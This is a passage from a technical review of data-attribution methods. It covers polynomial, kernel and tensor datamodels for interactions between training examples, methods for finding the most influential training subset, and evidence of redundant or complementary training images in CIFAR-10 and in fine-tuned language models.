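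The evidence for hierarchy also comes from a different setting. Butler and colleagues measured it in how language and image-captioning models respond when parts of their input, such as words or image patches, are hidden. When an interaction was strong, the groups left after dropping one member also had strong coefficients more than 80% of the time. Interactions between training examples may or may not follow the same pattern.

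For training data, Butler and colleagues reused the 300,000 CIFAR-10 models, with 50,000 single images as units, and analysed 60 test photographs. After adjusting for the logarithm of the number of units, the ratio of retrained models to units was about a fifth of the lowest ratio in their main tests on language and captioning models. The Möbius interactions describe the effect two images would have with no other training data, but every model was trained on 25,000 images. The scores therefore extrapolate far from the data used to estimate them.

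### Polynomials and kernels

With few enough units, one can fit every term up to a chosen degree. For 24 groups of training examples, a quadratic datamodel has 301 coefficients and a cubic one has 2,325. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients, can fit them all at once, or a sparse method can add terms one at a time and stop early. Both methods leave out interactions above the chosen degree.

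A kernel datamodel has no such cutoff. It predicts the output for a new subset from the outputs for similar subsets, meaning those that differ from it in few units. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which gives a similarity of exp(−γm) when m units differ. This kernel can represent interactions of any order, but it gives every unit equal weight. If only 6 of 24 units matter, differences in the other 18 still lower the similarity between two subsets.

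According to Heidari and colleagues, Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) developed polynomial and kernel datamodels of this kind in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*. As the title indicates, the units of attribution are whole training tasks rather than single examples.

### Low-rank tensors

Heidari and colleagues replaced the limit on degree with a limit on rank. For d units, there are 2^d possible subsets, and their outputs fill a table with d dimensions and two positions along each, for "present" and "absent". Such a table is called a tensor. One way to describe it compactly is as a sum of R products:

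f(S) ≈ Σ_r (α_r1 + β_r1 z_1)(α_r2 + β_r2 z_2) … (α_rd + β_rd z_d)

The smallest R that reproduces the table exactly is its CP rank (short for canonical polyadic). This form needs 2dR numbers instead of 2^d.

Suppose f is 1 only when all d units are present, so f = z_1 z_2 … z_d. Its degree is d because its only term involves every unit. But its rank is one because it is a single product, with every α equal to 0 and every β equal to 1. A rank-one datamodel can therefore represent f exactly with only 2d numbers, while a datamodel of degree less than d cannot represent it exactly.

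Redundancy is almost as compact. If any one of d sources is enough, then

f = 1 − (1 − z_1)(1 − z_2) … (1 − z_d)

For ten sources, multiplying this out gives 1,023 terms of every degree up to ten, but the original expression has only two products.

However, a simple function can have a high CP rank. Heidari and colleagues prove that if m queries each need a separate set of units, their average accuracy has a CP rank of exactly m. The proof also covers sets of one unit each, so a sum of 50 separate positive effects has rank 50, even though a linear datamodel represents it easily.

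Their second form, the tensor train, avoids this difficulty. Each unit has one small matrix for when it is present and another for when it is absent, and multiplying the chosen matrices in order gives the prediction. The multiplication carries a short list of numbers from each unit to the next. For an additive function, the list needs only a running total and a constant, so matrices of size two are enough. For redundant sources, the list only has to record whether any source has appeared so far. The order of the units can matter, because if interchangeable sources are far apart, the list may have to track several sets at once.

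### Reasoning tasks with known interactions

The main experiment by Heidari and colleagues used arithmetic chains designed to have strong interactions. A small transformer started from a number and applied three relations in turn, each adding a fixed amount modulo 31. There were ten sequences of relations and 24 groups of training examples. In each sequence, two of the relations depended on which groups were chosen for training. Three interchangeable groups taught each of these two relations, so the model needed at least one group from each set of three. The researchers retrained the model on up to 1,024 random subsets of the groups, or 0.0061% of the possible subsets, and tested the datamodels on 256 others.

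| Datamodel | Prediction error, 512 subsets | Prediction error, 1,024 subsets | Error for removing all sources of a relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Quadratic | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Cubic | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Sparse cubic | 0.635 | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| RBF kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| CP tensor | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

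The prediction errors are fractions of the variance, so always predicting the average would give an error of 1. The last column is the typical error in the predicted change in log probability, for datamodels fitted to 1,024 subsets. All the datamodels included a correction for the number of groups in a subset.

Both tensor methods predicted better from 512 subsets than any other method did from 1,024. Their advantage was smaller when predicting the effect of removing every source of a relation, where the CP tensor was only slightly better than the kernel. When predicting the effect of removing a single group, the tensor train was no better than a baseline that used only the number of remaining groups, because the other sources of the relation made up for the missing group.

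This task suits the tensor methods almost perfectly. Groups for the same relation contained identical examples, and training used only one copy of each, so the redundancy was exact. The ideal version of the function has degree six but a CP rank of only four. Even on this task, the choice of factorisation matters. A third tensor design, which arranges the units in a tree, had an error of 0.766 with 1,024 subsets, worse than the linear datamodel.

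In a 12-group version, each sequence needed three relations, and two groups taught each relation. Heidari and colleagues ranked all 220 triples of groups by predicted interaction to see whether the eight triples that covered all three relations came first. With 160 new retrainings and 17 existing outcomes, the tensor train had an average precision of 0.76, compared with 0.32 for the cubic datamodel and about 0.04 for a random order. With only 48 or 64 new retrainings, the cubic datamodel was better.

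Finding interactions also didn't guarantee a better choice of training data. When the researchers used each datamodel to recommend sets of four groups, every set from the cubic and kernel datamodels covered the three required relations, compared with 98% of those from the tensor train. In the 24-group task, after 1,024 retrainings, the tensor train's top recommendation covered the required relations for eight of the ten sequences, while the top recommendations from the cubic and kernel datamodels covered them for all ten.

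An eight-group version was small enough to retrain on all 256 subsets. Fitted to half of them, the tensor train had an error of 0.041, compared with 0.230 for the cubic datamodel and 0.259 for the kernel. Reducing the kernel to one score per group made its predictions less accurate. On subsets of four groups, its direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual outcomes, but sums of its Shapley values reached only 0.39. The linear datamodeling score uses such sums, so it can't measure how well a datamodel predicts interactions.

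In a separate test, Heidari and colleagues trained simple lookup tables on eight groups of facts, two of which taught the same relation. Using 64 of the 256 possible subsets of these groups, the CP tensor estimated Shapley values and interactions among pairs and triples of groups more accurately, on average, than the other methods.

### Fine-tuning language models on facts and news

The experiments on pretrained models are less artificial, and the gains are smaller. In one, Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on documents linking sports to kinds of music. There were ten groups of four documents, made up of a sport group and a music group for each of five associations. The study used 96 fine-tuning runs, covering 88 different subsets. They repeatedly split these subsets into a part for fitting and a part for testing, and measured how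 much of the variation each datamodel predicted:

| Datamodel | R² on held-out subsets |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.579 ± 0.048 |
| Linear, plus a term for each matched pair | 0.556 ± 0.054 |
| Quadratic | 0.565 ± 0.109 |
| CP tensor | 0.668 ± 0.084 |
| CP tensors of several ranks, averaged | 0.734 ± 0.061 |

The ranges are standard deviations over 15 splits of the same runs. The rise from 0.579 to 0.668 is about one standard deviation, but every method used the same splits, so the comparison is fairer than the ranges suggest. The result also depended on fitting. For the same CP tensor, choosing the best of eight starting points gave 0.616, while averaging all eight gave 0.719. The CP tensor and a quadratic datamodel each recovered four of the five expected sport–music pairs.

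The second experiment fine-tuned RoBERTa, a smaller language model, to sort news articles by topic. The eight groups of articles differed in length, duplication, wrong labels and mix of topics. Heidari and colleagues trained on all 256 subsets of the groups with six settings and three seeds, for a total of 4,608 runs. The tensor train, using 128 subsets, estimated the groups' Shapley values with a median relative error of 0.329, compared with 0.356 for the linear datamodel. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values directly, had an error of 0.123. Polynomial and kernel datamodels did better than the tensor models in all six settings across different numbers of observed subsets.

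### Retraining simple classifiers

Heidari and colleagues also retrained two fast classifiers, each on every subset of its ten groups of training examples. One used word counts to sort news articles by topic, with the articles on each topic divided into two or three groups. The other recognised human activities from sensor readings, with each group containing data from several people. The table shows median prediction errors as fractions of the variance.

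| Task | Subsets observed | Linear | Polynomial | RBF kernel | CP tensor | Tensor train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 128 | 0.522 | 0.208 | 0.131 | 0.062 | 0.041 |
| News topics | 512 | 0.479 | 0.044 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| Human activities | 128 | 0.761 | 0.671 | 0.713 | 0.756 | 0.743 |
| Human activities | 512 | 0.405 | 0.706 | 0.382 | 0.175 | 0.151 |

The linear datamodel's error on the news articles hardly fell with four times as many observations, so the datamodel was probably missing real interactions. One likely source is that each topic is split across several groups. Removing one of these groups leaves the classifier with other examples of the topic, but removing all of them leaves it with none.

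A model with lower prediction error may still estimate interactions inaccurately. A linear datamodel always gives an interaction of zero, so its error on interactions is the typical size of the true interactions. For Shapley interactions of pairs in the activity classifier, that error was 0.0500. With 352 observed subsets, the tensor train's error was 0.0453, only 9% lower than the error from assuming that no groups interact.

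The kernel was clearly more accurate than the tensor train on a different classifier, a logistic regression on a language model's internal representations. Three of the classifier's ten groups had flipped labels. With 717 of the 1,024 subsets, the error was 0.019 for the kernel and 0.062 for the tensor train, compared with a typical pair interaction of 0.230. The tensor methods also had no consistent advantage over the kernel when the units were 500 examples that could appear in a language model's prompt, a setting that involves no retraining.

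Interactions can also change during training, so whether two groups complement or duplicate each other may depend on when training stops. Heidari and colleagues trained models on arithmetic expressions with two to five operators, divided into eight groups, and measured accuracy every two passes through the data. For expressions with five operators, the two groups of five-operator examples were complementary around the time the model learned the task but redundant by the end, with a Banzhaf interaction of about −0.20. The share of the variation that no additive datamodel could explain peaked at about 66% and ended at about 22%.

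### Retrained models per pair

These experiments differ most in the number of retrained models per possible pair of units. The table shows how many models were available for the fit, except where the researchers repeatedly split the 88 subsets, in which case it shows all 88.

| Experiment | Units | Retrained models | Models per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear datamodels and ProxySPEX, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 single images | 300,000 | 0.0002 |
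| Linear datamodels, satellite photographs | 21,404 single images | 150,000 | 0.0007 |
| Tensor datamodels, 24-group reasoning | 24 groups | 1,024 | 3.7 |
| Tensor datamodels, sport and music | 10 groups of four documents | 88 | 2.0 |
| Tensor datamodels, news fine-tuning | 8 groups | 128 | 4.6 |
| Tensor datamodels, simple classifiers | 10 groups | 512 | 11.4 |

None of the tensor experiments that involved retraining had more than 24 units, and none used an image classifier. When each unit is a single CIFAR-10 image, there are over 4,000 pairs for every retrained model, so finding interactions depends on assuming that only a few pairs matter. Noise from retraining also makes interactions harder to find.

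Treating groups of images as units would improve the ratio of models to pairs. Dividing CIFAR-10 into 100 clusters would give 4,950 pairs, and 300,000 models would provide about 61 for each. But the datamodel could not measure interactions inside a cluster, because its members would always be present or absent together. If two near-identical pictures were in the same cluster, the cluster's effect would correctly include their joint effect, but it would not show that either picture alone would have been enough.

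### Learning to pool a group

A datamodel covers one fixed collection of units, so new training examples require more retraining. AirRep, a 2025 method for language models, instead uses the measured effects of subsets to train an encoder that turns each text into a list of numbers. A learned pooling step combines the lists for a group's texts into one, which is compared with the test input's list to score the group. The pooling uses attention, so each text's weight can depend on the others in the group, and the group's score need not be a sum of fixed scores for individual texts.

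Once trained, the encoder can score texts and groups it was not trained on, but the patterns it learned may not carry over to them. Like datamodels, it can learn about redundancy only if some of the measured subsets leave out all of the redundant examples, which random subsets rarely do when there are many such examples.

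## How is the group that matters most for one prediction found?

Influence functions, Newton steps and datamodels estimate the effect of a group that someone has already chosen. Someone who wants to know why a classifier labelled a cat "dog" must first find the group. Hu and colleagues call this task most influential subset selection. The goal is to find the group of at most k training examples whose removal changes the output most in a chosen direction.

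Checking every group is infeasible. CIFAR-10 has about 3 × 10⁴⁰ possible groups of ten training images. Retraining just once without each of its 1.25 billion pairs would take one GPU almost 700 years, and averaging over seeds would take even longer. Faster models don't help much. Huang and colleagues calculate that trying every way to drop 16 of the 16,500 households in the microcredit trial, at one second per regression, would take more than 10⁴⁶ years. Hu and colleagues cite a proof that a closely related problem in linear regression is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always finds the group that matters most.

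Some questions can be answered without finding the best group. Huang and colleagues ask only whether dropping some small group would reverse a conclusion, and an analyst would be about as worried if dropping three points out of 10,000 reversed it as if dropping two did. Refitting the model without the proposed group shows whether the conclusion really reverses, so a false alarm does little harm, but there is no such check for a group that the search missed.

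### Taking the highest single scores

The simplest search scores every example and takes the k highest scores. This finds the best group if the examples' effects add up exactly, but it can fail if they don't. Suppose the output is the sum of t, from the model with two copies of the same example, and a quantity that depends only on an unrelated third example. Removing either copy alone lowers the output by 0.043, and removing the third example alone lowers it by 0.2. The search therefore picks the third example and one of the copies. Removing that pair lowers the output by 0.243, whereas removing both copies lowers it by 0.952.

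These single scores are exact, so the search fails only because of the interaction. Inaccurate scores can make the search fail even when there is no interaction. Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 points with a slope of about −1 and added a single point at x = y = 1,000,000. The fitted slope is nearly 1 with the distant point and nearly −1 without it. But the line fitted with the distant point passes so close to it that its residual, and therefore its influence score, is almost zero. Influence functions picked an ordinary point as the most influential, while exact leave-one-out effects correctly identified the distant one.

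*Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) locates the failure of additivity in a ratio. For a least-squares model with a single parameter, the effect of removing a group R is

effect of R = Σ_R w_i / (C − Σ_R c_i)

where w_i is how hard example i pulls on the parameter (its residual times its feature), c_i is the curvature it contributes, and C is the total curvature. For the copies, w is 0.048, c is 1 and C is 2.1. Removing one gives 0.048/1.1 = 0.043, and removing both gives 0.095/0.1 = 0.952. The top and bottom of the ratio are both sums over the group, but the ratio itself is not.

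With one parameter, this form makes an exact search easy. Some group of size k has an effect of at least λ exactly when some group satisfies

Σ_R (w_i + λc_i) ≥ λC

The left side adds up one fixed score per example, so for a given λ only the k highest scores need to be checked. Repeating the check with different values of λ finds the largest effect that any group reaches. When the model has many parameters, the remaining curvature is a matrix, and the method no longer works.

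### Rescoring after each removal

A greedy search builds the group one example at a time. It removes the example with the highest score, retrains the model on the rest, rescores them, and repeats until the group has k members. Statisticians had proposed this for outliers by 1980, and Kuschnig and colleagues applied it to influential groups in 2021. The table compares the results for three small cases.

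| Training examples and their single effects | Top two by single score | Greedy search | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies (0.048 and 0.038), unrelated example (0.045) | 0.093 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| Cancelling pair (0.833 and 0.055), unrelated example (0.040) | 0.740 | 0.873 | 0.873 |
| Exact copies (0.043 each), unrelated example (0.200) | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.952 |

The near-copies have labels of 1 and 0.99 instead of 1 and 1. Greedy search removes the more influential one first. The other then supplies all the remaining evidence, so its effect rises from 0.038 to 0.9 and the search removes it next.

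In the least-squares example, removing both members of the cancelling pair changes the prediction less than removing one. Removing the first member changes the second's effect from 0.055 to −0.093, so greedy search does not select the second.

With the exact copies, greedy search removes the unrelated example first. The copies still look negligible after that, and the search can't undo its choice. If there were ten unrelated examples, each with an effect of 0.2, it would remove all ten before any of the copies.

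For cancellation, Hu and colleagues prove that greedy search finds the best pair if that pair includes the example with the largest single effect. The proof relies on assumptions about the labels and covers only pairs. Hu and colleagues also show that greedy search fails for redundant copies when some other example has a larger single effect.

Huang and colleagues found greedy search much more successful than these examples might suggest. It correctly picked out all ten points in their distant cluster, where the additive methods had failed. From the way they generated the data, one can calculate roughly how the slope changes as the cluster shrinks:

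| Cluster points remaining | Expected slope |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 0 | −1.00 |

The first removal lowers the slope by less than 0.01, and the last by more than 1. Greedy search succeeds because a cluster point has the largest effect even at the start, and each removal makes the remaining cluster points more influential.

Huang and colleagues also ran tests on real data on single cells, house prices and bird measurements. Greedy search with exact leave-one-out effects was the only method that passed every test, and they could make it fail only with artificial arrangements of data. Greedy search with influence functions failed on the single distant point because its first choice was wrong. However, they were looking for changes in the sign of one regression coefficient. In CIFAR-10, one of two near-identical pictures would have to rank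 above 49,998 other images to be chosen first.

A theorem from 1978 would guarantee greedy search at least 63% of the best possible value (a fraction of 1 − 1/e) if removal had diminishing returns. This property, called submodularity, means that a new member never adds more to a large group than to a smaller one contained in it. Complementary helpful examples behave this way. In the earlier model with a cat and a dog on grass, removing the first photograph lowers the prediction by 0.756, and removing the second lowers it by a further 0.196. Redundant examples do the opposite, since removing the first copy lowers the prediction by 0.043 and removing the second lowers it by a further 0.909. Hu and colleagues expected the guarantee not to apply, and the copies confirm this. Greedy search gets only 26% of the best value in the table, and it could get almost none with a weaker penalty and a less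 influential third example.

In neural networks, the main obstacle is the number of models that must be retrained. Greedy search with exact effects would need about 500,000 to build a group of ten CIFAR-10 images, even with one seed per model. Hu and colleagues instead scored images with influence functions, retraining and rescoring only after each removal. They tested this on a two-layer network for MNIST, averaging over five models and using further shortcuts to limit retraining. At every group size, rescoring found groups with a larger average effect than taking the top single scores did, and it more often found the group with the larger effect on a given test image. It also did better on a regression dataset and in a logistic regression, though nobody knows how close these groups came to the best ones.

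Hu and colleagues suggest instead choosing the whole group at once by maximising a second-order estimate of its effect. This would still not select the two exact copies, because the second-order estimate for removing both is 0.089, which is less than the effect of the unrelated example alone.

Other search methods for linear regression use mathematical programming. Moitra and Rohatgi's method solves a number of linear programs that grows like P^(P/2) for P coefficients, or about ten trillion for P = 20. Freund and Hopkins's method, which uses a commercial solver, missed the influential group in all three of Huang and colleagues' simulated datasets unless it started from a good initial guess.

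### Scoring a group by lost information

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, change what the search maximises. They score a group by how much more uncertain the output would be without it. To measure uncertainty, they approximate the trained network as linear in its parameters and treat its output on the test photograph as a Gaussian variable. The information loss from removing R is

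½ ln(variance without R / variance with all the data)

and its unit is the nat.

For the two copies, one can treat the penalty as a prior belief about t, and each copy as a measurement of t with a noise variance of 1. The variance of t is then 1/2.1 with both copies, 1/1.1 with one and 1/0.1 with neither. Removing one copy loses 0.32 nats of information, while removing both loses 1.52, more than twice as much, so the criterion reflects the redundancy. But it ignores labels, so it can't distinguish a group that helped the prediction from one that harmed it.

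Information loss lacks diminishing returns, so Tailor and colleagues also propose information gain, which measures how much uncertainty a group would remove if it were the entire training set. The first copy gains 1.20 nats and the second adds only 0.32, so maximising information gain favours diverse groups over duplicates. This helps when choosing training data, because picking the examples with the highest individual scores tends to produce redundant sets, as Heo and colleagues note. It can be a problem when explaining a prediction by removing examples, because the group that matters may consist of duplicates.

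Tailor and colleagues justify the substitute by proving that the two criteria agree when the assumed noise is very large. In that limit, both reduce to a sum of squared similarities between each training image and the test photograph, so neither accounts for interactions between training images.

They also state that information gain is submodular, which would guarantee that greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best value. This is true for information about all of a model's parameters, but it can fail for information about one output. In the model with a cat and a dog on grass, either photograph alone provides 0.11 nats of information about the prediction for the indoor cat, and the two together provide 1.52. If two other images each provided slightly more than 0.11 nats, greedy search could choose those and get about 0.20 nats in total, or 13% of the best value.

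In one test, Tailor and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 photographs that a ResNet-9 had classified correctly. For each photograph, they removed the training images that each method selected, retrained the network, and checked for a misclassification. The methods could select only training images from the photograph's own class. The information-based methods did best at every group size, but TRAK's curves mostly overlapped theirs, so choosing groups jointly had little advantage on this dataset over adding up good single scores. Once a photograph had been misclassified at one group size, the researchers did not test it at larger sizes, so an unlucky training run could raise the count of misclassifications but not lower it.

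In another experiment, the group that mattered most was known in advance. Tailor and colleagues put a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed those images' labels. The network then misclassified almost any photograph with such a pattern. For each class, 50 altered images trained the network to make the same mistake, so they were highly redundant.

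| Method | Share of the 50 altered images among its top 50 |
|---|---|
| Information loss | 100% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 98.5% |
| Information gain | 97.4% |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 5.8% |
| TRAK | 0.9% |

Plain similarity succeeded, so this search did not require a model of interactions. The influence methods probably failed because their scores get smaller as the network's error on a training image falls, and that error is close to zero for images the network has memorised. Similarity and lost information do not depend on this error.

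### Flipping a prediction with a datamodel

With a linear datamodel, the search itself is trivial, because the group with the largest predicted effect consists of the k images with the highest weights. Whether removing that group has the predicted effect is another matter. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by estimating each photograph's data support, the smallest group of training images whose removal makes retrained models misclassify the photograph on average. They defined this as an average margin below zero. The procedure had four steps:

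1. Take the 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280 training images with the highest weights.
2. Train 20 models without each of these groups and average their margins on the photograph.
3. Interpolate to find the group size at which the average margin reaches zero.
4. Add 20% more images to allow for error.

They applied it to 300 random CIFAR-10 test photographs, 30 from each class.

| Share of test photographs | Estimated number of training images to remove |
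|---|---|
| 20% | fewer than 40 |
| Over 25% | fewer than 100 |
| About 50% | 250 or fewer |

The paper's introduction gives a figure of fewer than 200 for half the photographs, which may leave out the extra 20%.

Ilyas and colleagues then checked the estimates by retraining. When they removed the selected group without the extra images, the retrained models misclassified only 67% of the photographs. This is expected because the third step aims for a margin of exactly zero, where small errors can change the outcome. When they also removed the extra 20%, the figure rose to 92%.

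They ran the same search with other rankings in place of the datamodel's weights. These came from influence functions for the network's last layer, TracIn, distance between internal representations, and a random order within the photograph's class. The best of these needed more than 600 training images to flip 20% of the photographs, compared with 40 for the datamodel. Retraining confirmed the estimates from these rankings for only 60% of photographs.

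The datamodel used 300,000 retrained models, so the comparison was not at equal compute. But the representation distances might not have matched the datamodel even with more models, since averaging them over as many as 1,000 models made no discernible difference.

The estimates are upper limits on the data support, because a smaller group could exist that the weights don't reveal. For example, if any one of ten redundant copies is enough to support the prediction, each would have a weight near zero, and this search would not select them. Ilyas and colleagues looked for hidden effects by removing up to 2,560 images with zero weight, and the margin hardly changed. But they picked these images at random, so they would rarely have removed every member of a small redundant group.

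A datamodel with interactions could in principle find such groups. Heidari and colleagues used 24 groups of arithmetic examples, and a computer could quickly evaluate a fitted datamodel for all 134,596 ways of removing six of them. With 50,000 separate images, there are too many combinations to evaluate, so the search would again have to be greedy or limited to a shortlist.

### Why a flip does not establish an interaction

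These flips are good evidence that removing fairly small groups can have strong joint effects, but such effects can also be additive. Suppose a photograph has a margin of 2, and 40 training images each contribute 0.06 to it, independently of one another. Removing any one of them leaves a margin of 1.94, while removing all 40 lowers it to −0.4. Removing the group therefore flips the prediction even though every interaction between the images is zero and no single removal comes close to flipping it.

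Removing each image lowers the margin by the same 0.06. The classification stays correct after 33 removals and becomes wrong after the 34th, when the margin crosses the threshold at zero. Looking only at whether the answer is correct therefore makes the last removal seem decisive.

Another result from Ilyas and colleagues suggests that many of their flips were roughly additive. As a shortcut, they estimated a photograph's data support by counting how many of its highest weights they had to add up before the sum exceeded its average margin. These estimates correlated strongly with those from retraining. If joint effects had differed from the sums by large and irregular factors, the shortcut should have worked badly.

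But the shortcut can't rule out interactions, because the weights of an interacting pair can still sum to its joint effect. The search also selects groups with high weights, so it excludes the redundant groups that a linear datamodel misses. To establish an interaction, researchers would have to retrain the model without parts of the group and without all of it, then compare the margins.

### Groups fixed in advance

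Dividing the training set into groups beforehand and scoring each group as a unit avoids most of the search. The groups might be clusters of similar images, or all images from one photographer or website. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* applies this approach to gradient methods. The gradient of a group's total loss takes about as long to compute as the gradient for one image, if the group fits into a single batch. The table gives running times in seconds for CIFAR-10.

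| Method | Single images | Groups of 64 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 558 | 31.6 | 18 times |
| Influence functions, Fisher approximation | 497 | 40.5 | 12 times |
| TRAK | 1,814 | 210 | 9 times |
| Influence functions, LiSSA approximation | 835 | 452 | 1.8 times |

The two versions of influence functions differ in how they approximate the Hessian. Grouping saves less time with LiSSA because much of the computation is in steps that grouping doesn't speed up.

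Scoring images in groups worked almost as well as scoring them individually when the images in each group had similar gradients. The researchers removed between 1% and 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images, starting with the highest-scoring groups, and retrained the network. Test accuracy fell by roughly the same amount for groups of 1, 4, 16 and 64. Random groups worked less well. On MNIST, the highest-scoring random group of 64 was a roughly even mixture of images with positive and negative scores, while the highest-scoring gradient cluster contained only images with positive scores. These tests measured accuracy over a whole test set, so they don't show how well a cluster explains one prediction.

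The faster version also changes the Fisher approximation by squaring the total gradient of each group instead of adding up the squared gradient of each image. According to the paper, the two results should be close when the gradients within a group are aligned. But for ten identical gradients of size 1, the sum of the squares is 10, while the square of the sum is 100. If no other images contribute curvature in that direction, the group's score is a tenth of what it should be. When clusters differ in size, this error could rank large sets of near-duplicates too low.

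Fixed groups also make direct retraining practical. Dividing CIFAR-10 into groups of 64 gives 782 groups. Training one model for each left-out group, plus one on the full data, would take less than four hours on a single GPU. Repeating this with twenty seeds would take about three days.

A high score for a cluster doesn't mean that its members interact. A group's influence-function score is the sum of its members' scores, and retraining without the group measures only their total effect. A joint effect of 0.952 could come from two redundant copies with single effects of 0.043 each, or from two unrelated images with single effects of 0.476 each. Telling these cases apart requires retraining again with each image removed separately. If the clustering puts the copies in different groups, removing either group leaves the other copy in place, so both groups may look unimportant.

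## What joint effects have been reported in image classifiers?

Removing a group of training images can flip a prediction even if the images don't interact, because their individual effects can add up. Researchers have looked for interactions by fitting datamodels with interaction terms, measuring the influence of near-duplicates, and comparing training sets of different sizes. Most of this work uses CIFAR-10.

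### Pairs and triples found by ProxySPEX

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX, their boosted-tree method, to the 300,000 CIFAR-10 models that Ilyas and colleagues had trained on random halves of the data. For 60 test photographs, six from each class, they looked for Möbius interactions between individual training images.

Because the sign of an interaction is reversed for harmful images, Butler and colleagues sorted sets of images according to their labels:

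| Labels in the set | Top complementary set | Top redundant set |
|---|---|---|
| All match the test photograph | Most positive interaction | Most negative interaction |
| At least one differs | Most negative interaction | Most positive interaction |

Each column gives two candidates, and the rule keeps the one with the larger absolute value. Suppose the test photograph shows a cat. If the most negative interaction between two cats is −0.3, and the most positive interaction in a pair that includes at least one other animal is 0.2, then the two cats are the top redundant pair.

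The paper shows the top pairs for 30 of the 60 test photographs. In the redundant pairs, the training images closely resemble each other and the test photograph. In the complementary pairs, the images often seem to contribute different features that together clarify the classification, and some pairs combine images from different classes. These descriptions are based on visual inspection of the images.

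The main text describes the six test photographs in the main figure as randomly selected. According to the appendix, they are the six out of 60 with the strongest interactions among three training images, so they are not typical. The 30 photographs with pairs are a fairer sample, but the rule always returns a pair, even when all of a photograph's interactions are negligible.

### Problems with the rule

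Butler and colleagues call their rule a heuristic and give an example where it fails. For one photograph of a frog, the set that the rule identifies as complementary contains redundant pictures of birds. They attribute the error to strong interactions between these pictures and other images.

The conversion from Fourier coefficients shows how this can happen. A pair's Banzhaf interaction, which averages over all possible sets of other training images, is four times the pair's own coefficient. Its Möbius interaction is four times the sum of the coefficients of every group that contains the pair. Suppose the only nonzero coefficients in that sum are 0.01 for a pair of bird images and −0.03 for the pair with a third image. If both images in the pair harm the prediction, the Banzhaf interaction of 0.04 makes them redundant, but the Möbius interaction of 4 × (0.01 − 0.03) = −0.08 makes them complementary.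 The Banzhaf interaction is the better guide to the models in this study, because they all trained on 25,000 images rather than two or three.

The rule also assumes that images from other classes lower the margin. In the earlier least-squares example, photographs of a dog on grass and a cat on grass are complementary for the prediction on an indoor cat because their interaction is positive. The rule would count this interaction as redundancy because the dog's label differs from the test photograph's.

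Gradient-based estimates by Heo and colleagues also suggested redundancy within classes and complementarity between similar images of different classes, but these results are harder to compare with those of Butler and colleagues because the two studies use "complementary" differently. For a cat photograph and a training pair of one cat and one dog, Butler and colleagues call a negative interaction in the margin complementary. Heo and colleagues call a pair complementary when it lowers the loss by more than the sum of the two images' separate effects, which normally corresponds to a positive interaction in the margin. Both studies can therefore report complementary pairs across classes without having found the same effect.

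For triples, the sign fails even when all three images help. The Möbius interaction of three images is

f(all three) − sum of f(each pair) + sum of f(each alone) − f(none)

The table applies this to three simple cases:

| Three helpful images | f with one | f with any two | f with all three | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Any one is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
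| Any two are enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Three interchangeable images get the same score as three images that work only in combination, so both sets count as complementary under the rule. The pairwise interactions within each triple would distinguish these cases, because they are −1 when any one image is enough and 0 when all three are necessary. The labels on the triples in the main figure are therefore less reliable than those on the pairs.

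### The missing comparison with a linear fit

For CIFAR-10, Butler and colleagues report neither the trees' accuracy on unseen training subsets nor a comparison with a linear datamodel. They also did not retrain the model with any of the sets they found removed. Their main experiments measured how language and captioning models respond when parts of an input are hidden. There, they tested ProxySPEX on 1,000 new combinations of hidden parts for each input, and it predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% more faithfully than a linear fit.

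This gap is serious because linear datamodels already predict these margins well. If the trees predict margins for new subsets no better than linear datamodels do, there is little reason to believe the interactions extracted from the trees. Butler and colleagues warn that interactions from a poorly fitting tree model may not be representative. They also present the small number of retrained models per image as evidence that the method is efficient, but that is an advantage only if the interactions are real.

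Ilyas and colleagues estimated the lowest error any predictor could reach on a single training run, given the randomness of training, and compared the linear datamodels' error with it. Adding the trees' error to this comparison would show whether interactions explain any of the remaining difference.

The existing models also allow a more direct check of any one pair, without trees. The 300,000 training sets fall into four groups of about 75,000, according to whether they contain both images, only the first, only the second, or neither. Researchers can use the average margin in each group to calculate the pair's average interaction in half-sized training sets. A triple needs eight groups of about 37,500. For a fair test, researchers would have to choose the pairs using some of the models and check them on the rest.

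### Near-duplicates and self-influence

Redundancy is simpler to look for among near-duplicates, because there is a clear reason to expect it there. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) studied how near-duplicates affect memorisation in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. A common measure of memorisation is self-influence, which is how much including an example in the training set lowers the model's loss on that example. The researchers estimated it by training many models on random subsets of the data and subtracting the average loss on the example when it was included from the average loss when it was left out. They estimated the influence of every other training example on that example's loss in the same way.

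Their clearest experiment used text. They took 1,000 unique question-answer pairs, plus 100 others that each appeared as an original and four altered copies. In each copy, a random token (a word or part of a word) replaced one token of the answer. They then fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, giving each example a 50% chance of being in each training set.

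| Average | Unique examples | Examples with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| Overlap of generated answer with true answer (BLEU score) | 0.070 | 0.363 |

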